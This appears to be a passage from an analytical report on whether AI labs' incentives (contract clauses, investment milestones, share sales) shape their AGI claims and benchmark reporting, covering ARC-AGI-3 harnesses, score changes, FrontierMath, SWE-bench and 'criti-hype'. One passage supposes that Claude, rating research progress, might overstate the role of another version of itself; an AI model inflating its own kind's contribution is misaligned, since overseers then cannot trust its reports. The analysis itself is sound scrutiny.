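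Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was complaining about companies judging their own work, and he could have done so while expecting AGI soon. The headline on Landymore's article, that Microsoft no longer believed OpenAI could achieve AGI, therefore goes too far. Nadella's scepticism suited Microsoft as a party to the contract, but the company had also put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to encourage excitement about OpenAI's prospects.

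The Journal also reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, but the charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have argued that an excellent programmer can automate many other jobs, but that would have been another forecast. Microsoft could have sued, and a long court case would have been risky for both companies.

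The report relies on unnamed sources at a time when leaks could have helped either side. Executives also discuss many things they never do, and OpenAI made no such declaration. But if the report is right, some of OpenAI's leaders considered choosing a definition of AGI for its effect on a contract. That is more direct evidence of motive than Brian Merchant's timeline of when OpenAI mentioned AGI.

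### The paper that OpenAI didn't publish

The clause may also have affected research. In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale for measuring progress toward AGI. The levels ran from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The Decoder reported that, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg, the company planned to share the scale more widely soon.

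In June 2025 Kylie Robison reported in WIRED that OpenAI researchers had also written an unreleased paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". The September 2024 draft seen by WIRED avoided a single definition of AGI because the researchers considered the concept too vague and binary. It placed most of OpenAI's models at the first level, with some approaching the second.

If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2025, Microsoft's lawyers could have pointed to OpenAI's own paper, which put OpenAI's recent models near the bottom of the scale and questioned whether AGI was a threshold at all. WIRED's sources said people inside OpenAI had raised the Microsoft partnership as a reason to hold the paper back.

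An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had held off publishing to protect the partnership, and described the five levels as an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific paper. Another source told WIRED that the paper wasn't published because it fell short of OpenAI's technical standards.

That explanation is plausible. A scale like this is mostly a set of definitions, and reviewers can reasonably ask how to measure whether a model had reached level three. But Google DeepMind researchers had published their own "levels of AGI" in 2023, so a leading lab could consider such work worth releasing. OpenAI could also have published its own scale as a blog post with more modest claims.

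The dates don't show which explanation is right either. The AGI clause was already in force when OpenAI told its staff about the scale and reportedly planned to share it, so the clause alone can't explain why the paper stayed private. The renegotiation with Microsoft could, because the talks made any official statement about AGI more sensitive. Both explanations could also be true, since a company may apply its technical standards more strictly to a paper that could cause it trouble.

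WIRED's report therefore gives reason to suspect that the clause discouraged publication, but it doesn't establish it. The reviewers' comments on the draft could settle the question, particularly if they showed what changes the researchers would have had to make. If the suspicion is right, the contract led OpenAI to withhold a modest assessment of its own models, not to publish an exaggerated claim. Outsiders could have used that assessment to check later claims.

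### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion to follow. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but would have to buy them if OpenAI listed on the stock market or met "specified milestones". The published copy of the agreement, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), omits the milestones. GeekWire reports that Amazon would have had five business days after either event to buy the remaining shares. The obligation would expire at the end of 2028.

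Many people think the hidden milestone in the signed agreement was AGI, but this is conjecture that began with reporting on a draft. Two days before the deal, The Information reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that $35 billion would depend on either a listing or an AGI milestone. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) notes that the companies were still negotiating, so the final wording may have been different. After they signed, The Verge and others speculated that the milestone was AGI, and Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the same reading. But a later Financial Times report, as relayed in the Greek outlet LiFO's *Amazon*, described the milestone as the launch of an innovative product.

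Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause, but he was describing deals like Microsoft's, in which rights or payments ended at AGI. An AGI milestone in Amazon's deal would have released money instead. His statement is therefore consistent with a deal that had this milestone but no clause that stopped at AGI.

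If the milestone was AGI, reaching it would have let OpenAI receive $35 billion sooner, an amount equal to almost nine years of revenue payments at $4 billion a year. In return, Amazon would have received shares at a price fixed in February. If OpenAI had built AGI, those shares would probably have been worth much more than Amazon was paying. OpenAI would have gained most from a false claim if its prospects had worsened and nobody else would buy shares at the February price. Amazon would therefore have had good reason to insist on a milestone that OpenAI couldn't meet just by declaring it.

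Amazon has since paid the full $35 billion. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion of it in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI hadn't gone public, and according to LiFO, neither condition had been met. Amazon gave no reason for paying.

Under the agreement, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI had reached the milestone and sent notice. Amazon bought only some of them in the second quarter, so that purchase was probably voluntary, although the agreement also allowed partial purchases if the law prevented a full one. Amazon had ordinary reasons to buy early, since it had locked in the price and OpenAI had promised to spend a further $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years. The payments are therefore not evidence that anyone at Amazon thought OpenAI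 had reached AGI.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI made another commitment about AGI in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with it and start helping. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could therefore have something to lose by saying that such a project is close to AGI.

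The promise gives OpenAI a reason not to say that a careful rival is close to AGI and ahead of it, but no reason to avoid saying that it is close itself. If OpenAI could claim to have reached AGI first, the promise would no longer apply, because no rival could then get there before it.

The promise has done little to constrain OpenAI so far. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast very powerful systems within two years. OpenAI would have had to help Anthropic if it had thought the forecast was likely to come true, judged Anthropic to be ahead, and considered such systems AGI. OpenAI kept competing, which is consistent with disagreeing on any of those points. The charter has no outside judge, and a rival would have trouble enforcing it in court. At most, the promise gives OpenAI's executives a reason to avoid praising a competitor's progress too highly.

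Altman may be moving away from the term AGI altogether. In 2026 he published a statement called "Our Principles", and TechRadar's reviewer was struck by its lack of reference to AGI compared with his earlier writing.

### What OpenAI said after the clause was gone

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft had ended four months earlier and Amazon had already paid in full, so OpenAI could not gain under either contract by saying that AGI had arrived.

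Shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources, Information Age reports. He said declaring AGI would have no significance, but also that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. He suggested that the era might have begun with the model's ability to operate a computer.

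The two men disagreed less than their most quotable lines suggest, and mainly over whether the term "AGI" was worth using. Both thought AGI had more or less arrived and treated the exact threshold as unimportant.

Explanations of OpenAI's claims about AGI differ on how those claims should have changed after the clause was removed in April. If OpenAI had used the clause to pressure Microsoft by talking up AGI, it should have done so less once that pressure was useless. If executives had been careful because a casual remark could start a legal dispute, they should have spoken more freely. If they mainly talk about AGI to attract investors, the claims should follow share sales, and if they are reporting what they see, the claims should follow better models. In either of these last two cases, removing the clause should have made no difference.

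The first explanation fits the evidence least well, because OpenAI's president came closer to declaring AGI when he had nothing to gain from it under the contract. It could still be right, since the clause may have encouraged such talk until April and something else may have encouraged it afterwards.

Brockman's remark at the briefing that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract gives some support to the idea that the clause had made executives careful, because it shows he knew the contractual risk had gone. But he was answering a question about a formal declaration, which would have reminded anyone of the clause, so his reply doesn't prove that he would have kept quiet a year earlier. Nor had the clause stopped OpenAI's leaders from making bold forecasts. In January 2025, while it was in force, Altman wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". If the clause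 restrained anyone, it probably discouraged them from saying that AGI had arrived, rather than from predicting that it would arrive soon.

Two other changes make the test hard to interpret. Astra was much stronger than the models OpenAI had when the clause ended, and it solved puzzles that nearly all earlier AI had failed. That alone might have made someone with no stake in OpenAI more willing to use the term AGI. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Information Age quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term but thought it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to achieve it to keep raising money. López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, called the statements a marketing strategy to attract investment.

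They may be right, but the timing fits the launch of a much better model and a share sale equally well. Altman's remarks are also hard to explain as part of a plan to sell AGI to investors, since he had just told the public that the word meant very little. He might have been preparing them for a different word, because in the same interview he said that people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Counting only mentions of AGI would miss that change.

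Ending the clause also removed an outside check on claims of AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI couldn't have benefited from declaring AGI without persuading independent experts. The panel had faults, including a secret definition, but it would have required someone outside the company to examine the claim. In September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without submitting the claim for review. Siegler thought the term had become pure marketing and asked what OpenAI had to lose by using it. For a company about to sell shares, one risk is liability under securities law for misleading investors, but that law doesn't provide a panel to decide what counts as AGI.

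Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could separate some of these explanations. Anthropic never had Microsoft's AGI clause, but its models were also improving, and Information Age reports that it was also preparing to sell shares. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that before April 2026 executives at each company said once a month that AGI had arrived, and that afterwards OpenAI's said it five times a month and Anthropic's four. OpenAI's claims would have increased by four a month and Anthropic's by three, so removing the clause could account for only about one of OpenAI's four extra claims. The comparison would be better than looking at OpenAI alone, though imperfect, because the companies launch models at different times and their leaders have different habits of speech.

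Microsoft's statements could provide another test, because its incentives changed in the opposite direction. While the clause existed, a declaration of AGI threatened Microsoft's rights and income. Now Microsoft mostly has reason to welcome one, since it still owns a large part of OpenAI and that stake gains value when investors are excited. If Nadella was sceptical in 2025 because of the contract, he should have become more willing to talk about AGI after April 2026. If he is still just as sceptical, he probably meant what he said about benchmark hacking.

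## Whether the labs' reported results hold up when others check them

Outsiders can rerun many of the tests that OpenAI cited when it announced an "AGI era", though they can't check the announcement itself that way. An outsider's result may differ from a lab's because somebody made an error, such as misreading a source. The lab may also have tried several versions or settings and published the most flattering result, which is called selection. Or the two may have tested under different conditions, such as with better software around the model, in which case both results can be right. Honest errors should hurt a lab about as often as they help it, so a long run of errors in its favour would be suspicious.

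### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from test conditions. The benchmark consists of puzzle games, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why the harness, the software that runs the model through the games, affects the result. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's software keeps the reasoning and summarises a long record instead of cutting it.

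ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The "Provider Adapter" is the harness that uses OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
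| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than on the standard harness at the highest setting. Its best run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

Which score to quote depends on the question being asked. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Astra's customers can use the memory features too, so 99.9% is a better guide to the results they would get on games like these. Live Science reported that the adapter was proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features any developer can call. Both descriptions may be fair, since any customer can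 switch the features on for OpenAI's models, but a rival lab can't run its own model through them.

OpenAI's comparison with older models is harder to defend. Its launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the older models' scores came from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote but didn't mention that the others had used a different one. It had already shown in July that the same two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If the settings had the same proportional effect on the unpublished games, Sol would have scored about 22%.

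TNW reports that Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in a like-for-like comparison, and acknowledges that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched scores. Astra was still a large improvement on Sol. Its lead over Opus 5 is less certain, because TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing that the standard test understated its models' abilities, but its July post made a good case that Sol could do much more than its official score suggested. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

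OpenAI made another uneven comparison in November 2026, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. It said the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a substitute model stepped in. The missing tasks probably didn't change the order. If GPT-6 Astra's score was still the 59.3% that OpenAI had published in September, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable about 59%. Full marks on all nine tasks would have raised Fable only to

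(0.59 × 113 + 9) / 122, or about 62%.

The choice of test mattered more. Inc. Russia reports that Fable 5.2 scored about 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 62 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis builds from many benchmarks.

### Scores that changed on launch day

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the September launch page and found that several numbers had changed within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The reported score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. But OpenAI also raised two Anthropic scores on a medical test, which narrowed its own lead.

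OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Scores on small tests do vary a lot. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so a drop of ten points amounts to about four problems. The hallucination result is harder to judge because OpenAI's system card omits the number of questions in the test, as the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini. With 100 questions, the change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it would mean about 220 fewer wrong answers, too many for chance to be a likely explanation.

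OpenAI later restored the original figures on its page, 4.2% for Astra and 87.8% for Fable, so error or changing test conditions seem more likely than a plan to mislead. Still, people who read the page on the first evening saw numbers that made Astra look better.

One change does look like OpenAI picking its best score. A draft it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the score ARC Prize recorded at maximum effort. The published page gave 99.9%, the score at high effort and the highest of the six adapter scores. OpenAI disclosed in a note that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The six scores average 98.3%, so choosing the highest added less than two points.

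Other testers confirmed some of Astra's gains. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on the firm's own, harder test, down from 92% for Sol. Astra also scored two points higher than Sol as a coding agent while using about a third as many tokens, the units of text that models process. On the firm's overall index, however, both models scored 61, five points behind Fable 5.1. OpenAI included those index results in its launch tables.

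### The benchmark OpenAI left out

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. The company's benchmark for such work, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a financial analysis. OpenAI featured GDPval when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that the model scored 70.9%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, and that OpenAI called it the first to perform at or above the level of human experts on well-specified tasks.

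TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that GDPval was missing from the Astra launch. OpenAI had still not reported a GDPval result by late October, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, in which Astra dropped about 80 Elo points below Sol. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale an 80-point gap means judges would prefer Astra's work about 39% of the time. OpenAI may have seen a similar drop and decided not to publish it.

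OpenAI may also have been replacing the benchmark. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on "GDPval v2", which uses longer projects. So OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra on the new version by November. Knowing when it ran that test and how the model scored on the old version would help show whether the omission was selective reporting. The new version is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

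OpenAI did publish some unflattering results. In five of the 40 rows in its launch tables, at least one Anthropic model beats Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65%.

### How the best of several runs raises a score

Rerunning a test can raise a lab's published score even if the lab has only one version of the model. Suppose the model's true score is 60, but chance makes each run come out at 58, 60 or 62 with equal probability. A single run will average 60. If the lab runs the test twice and publishes the better result, there are nine equally likely pairs. Five contain a 62, three have 60 as the higher score, and one has two 58s, so the published score averages

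(5 × 62 + 3 × 60 + 1 × 58) / 9, or about 60.9.

The average rises to 61.7 with five runs and to almost 62 with ten. If an equally good rival publishes a single run, the lab with ten will rank above it about 66% of the time and below it less than 1% of the time.

Labs did the same with private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 such versions from Meta before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but others can check the count against the Arena's records.

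Choosing the best version is reasonable if the lab then releases it. Meta instead picked an experimental version tuned for conversation, promoted its score, and released a different version for download, which ranked far lower. Forlini writes that Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted it had "fudged" them.

Labs can also choose who sees a model first. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics hadn't. OpenAI's launch page quotes several early customers, all of them pleased. Marcus nevertheless called Astra impressive and a "genuine advance", based on multiple reports he had seen. He had his own reason to welcome it, because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize found that Astra described the games in compact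 symbols.

### FrontierMath and the o3 score

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath benchmark, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, gave o3 a score of about 10% in results published on 18 April 2025, after the model's release.

BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better software or a different set of problems, since Epoch's test had 290 problems and an earlier version had 180. The new problems can't explain the whole gap. If o3 had solved 25% of the original 180, all 45 of those problems were still in the larger set, and it solved none of the others, it would still have scored 45/290, or about 15.5%.

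The model had also changed. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI researcher, who said the company had adjusted the released o3 to make it cheaper to run and more useful in general. ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version, said every released version used less computing power. The gap therefore came mainly from test conditions, but OpenAI chose to promote the higher score, which came from a version customers couldn't buy.

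OpenAI's funding of the benchmark raised a more serious suspicion. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention the company. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* adds that OpenAI owned the problems it had paid for, and that Epoch was holding back a set whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch had apologized and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

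No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. One could check by comparing a model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its score on those whose solutions Epoch held back. But Epoch planned to hold back only 50 solutions. If a model can solve about a quarter of such problems, chance alone will often move its score on 50 of them by six percentage points in either direction, so the comparison would reveal only heavy cheating.

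In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected edition of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the official answer is wrong, so some earlier scores may have been too low. On the corrected edition of the hardest tier, Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was so easy for the best models that it no longer separated them.

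### A test that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real software faults a model can repair, using tests to check each repair. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, and The Decoder reports that the company claimed a score of 80% for GPT-5.2. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

OpenAI's audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct repairs, which lowers scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. A model that had memorised the original repair could pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail.

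OpenAI cast doubt on its own scores as well as its competitors' by publishing the audit. Anthropic's best model was slightly ahead on the benchmark at the time, so OpenAI had little to lose by abandoning it. But the audit's evidence didn't depend on OpenAI's motives, and in September Epoch also rated the benchmark "flawed".

### Disputed and confirmed discoveries

When a lab says its model has discovered something, critics have to check both that the result is right and that it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, mathematical questions collected from the work of Paul Erdős. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom's site marked a problem as "open" if he didn't know of a solution,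 and GPT-5 had found solutions to the ten in published papers.

The mistake was about what "open" meant, and it made GPT-5 look much more capable than it was. Finding forgotten papers is still useful, and models soon did more. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less autonomously, and that nobody had found the same result in earlier papers, only similar ones. Anyone who remembered only Weil's retraction would have underestimated what AI could do three months later.

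On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is about credit, since the enzyme system could be real and new to science even if Claude contributed little. To settle it, an outsider would need the group's dated records and its exchanges with Claude, which would show what the researchers knew before the model made each suggestion. Anthropic and the researchers each benefit if readers give their own side more of the credit. If the group's account is accurate, Anthropic told the story selectively, giving too little weight to the human work.

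OpenAI has published more mathematics than anyone could check quickly. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. The Next Web reported that many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

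A Lean proof rules out almost any mistake in the reasoning. But people still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the one in the manuscript, and search for earlier work, as the Erdős episode showed. The number of manuscripts is therefore weak evidence of how much new mathematics the model produced. Specialists who already work on the same question can check individual results more quickly. At the Astra launch, for example, OpenAI published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, when the best earlier result was 240.

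Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a much more convincing test in 2020 at CASP, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers chose proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, and independent assessors compared the entrants' predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of the other entrants.

### Labs' figures about their own work

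Outsiders can't test what happens inside a lab that way. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, but that doesn't mean its research now moves five times as fast.

Suppose programming takes up 40% of the time on a research project, and researchers spend the rest planning, waiting for experiments and studying the results. If AI does 80% of the programming instantly, the project will take

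0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

of the time it took before, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast. If people then spend a tenth of the original time reviewing the AI's code, it will be only about 1.3 times as fast. Even instant programming couldn't double the speed of a project unless programming had taken at least half the time. Anthropic's code figure is therefore consistent with its own finding that it had seen no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. That finding isn't free of interest either, since a lab that announced such a doubling would invite stricter oversight.

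In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, and a model might overstate the role of another version of itself. But the same bias in both months couldn't have produced the rise, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the work people led would have put the February figure at 10% or more. The increase could still be misleading if Anthropic changed the rater, or if the rater was more likely to overstate Claude's role in later work. Human experts could check by rating a random sample from each month without knowing which month it came from.

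OpenAI set its goal of an "automated research intern" in advance, which makes it easier to check than a goal announced afterwards, but OpenAI judged the result itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but many people would expect an intern to need less help.

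In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to help improve AI, the first time it had given a public model that rating. Inc. Russia notes that such ratings describe what a model could do rather than what it has done.

Outside studies have found that AI has a smaller effect on finished work than on activity. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. More code can mean more unfinished projects or unwanted programs. These findings don't contradict the labs' own figures, because the labs have unusually skilled staff and better models than the public can use.

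In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often AI research fails, and an author may judge someone else's answer to the same question harshly. Still, the rejections illustrate why a lab's count of completed tasks should come with an outside judgement of the quality of the work.

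### What a fair sample of claims would need

The cases here can't show how often labs exaggerate, because most became known through a dispute. Suppose a lab makes 200 claims and exaggerates 20. If reporters write about all 20 and 10 of the accurate ones, two-thirds of the claims in the news will be exaggerated, compared with 10% of all claims. A lab's own list of successes would be skewed the other way.

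A fair sample would start with every claim that several labs made in a given period, including results in tables that nobody quoted. Researchers would draw claims at random before they knew which had failed. They would also decide in advance which test conditions count as comparable and how large a gap between the reported and rechecked results counts as a failure. Otherwise, on the same evidence, a critic could call Astra's 99.9% false and OpenAI could call it confirmed. The sample should include tests that a lab used to report and then dropped, as OpenAI did with GDPval, since a list of published scores would miss them. Sceptics' claims about what models can't do should be sampled and checked in the same way.

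Researchers would also have to report how many claims they couldn't check, instead of leaving them out or assuming they were true. In OpenAI's launch tables for Astra, eight of the 40 rows are labelled internal, so an outsider would need the company's help to reproduce those results.

A study of how often labs exaggerate their results would have to be fairly large. If researchers checked 50 random claims and found five exaggerated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. To reliably distinguish a lab that exaggerates 10% of its claims from one that exaggerates 20%, they would need to check about 200 claims from each.

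## Whether warnings of danger are a form of advertising, and when labs gain by understating

AI labs have warned for years that their systems could help criminals or escape human control, yet their sales have kept growing, whereas a car maker that called its own cars deadly would lose customers. Some critics conclude that the warnings are a form of advertising, since an AI that could threaten humanity sounds easily powerful enough to do office work.

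### How a warning could help the company that gives it

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* lists and rejects several versions of the charge that AI labs warn of danger out of self-interest. One is that danger makes the product sound impressive. Another is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is that labs want governments to trust only a few large companies with AI and ban everyone else.

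Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that AI labs have spent years presenting their staff as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the labs now seem to believe this themselves. It also argues, as Bender and Hanna do, that boosters and doomers both end up advertising the technology's power.

Critics can also do a company's advertising for it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but treats them as frightening. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that it is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, which Doctorow compares to selling a mind-control ray. Anyone who warns the public about this power is repeating Meta's sales pitch.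 A company's sincere opponents may therefore spread criti-hype without any plot.

OpenAI provided an early example in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI itself used milder language in its announcement, calling the decision an experiment and admitting that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

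OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August two computer science graduates had trained and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. GPT-2 was much less dangerous than the headlines suggested, and OpenAI got a lot of publicity a month before it restructured to take investment. But machine-written spam did become a nuisance once models improved, so the worry was premature rather than silly. Safety and commercial motives are also hard to separate. When OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers in 2020, it again cited safety, but by then it was also selling access.

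### Distraction and the replies to the charge

A post called *AGI Hype* sets out the distraction argument by comparing four outcomes. AGI either happens or doesn't, and policy aims at either AGI or the narrower AI that companies sell now. The industry does best if policy aims at AGI and AGI never comes, because companies can then sell narrower AI under loose rules. The post acknowledges that nobody can prove what executives intend. The argument also depends heavily on AGI not arriving, since the post calls the effects on the industry "unclear" if AGI does arrive.

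A 2023 statement by OpenAI's leaders fits this argument. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for oversight of superintelligence but warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as The Decoder reported. Everything OpenAI sold then was far below that bar, so the proposal would have cost the company nothing that year. Someone sincerely worried about superintelligence might propose the same exemption, since strict inspections of a homework helper would waste inspectors' time.

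In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time, however, so the distraction could still happen in a parliament.

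The best reply to the advertising charge is that many people who warn of danger have nothing to sell. Astral Codex Ten cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. That is the survey's highest result, and the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was worded. Even 38% is too large to attribute to lab marketing. Other people risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause when he left in 2024, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up more when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

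The warnings also predate the companies. Altman gave his before OpenAI existed, and Astral Codex Ten traces Dario Amodei's to 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei might not repeat his warnings today if they hurt sales, but their early date makes it unlikely that he invented them to sell Claude.

For years, most heads of the largest technology companies played down fear of AI, which suggests that fear did not help sell it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. All three had products that regulators might restrict, so their reassurance deserves the same suspicion as the labs' warnings.

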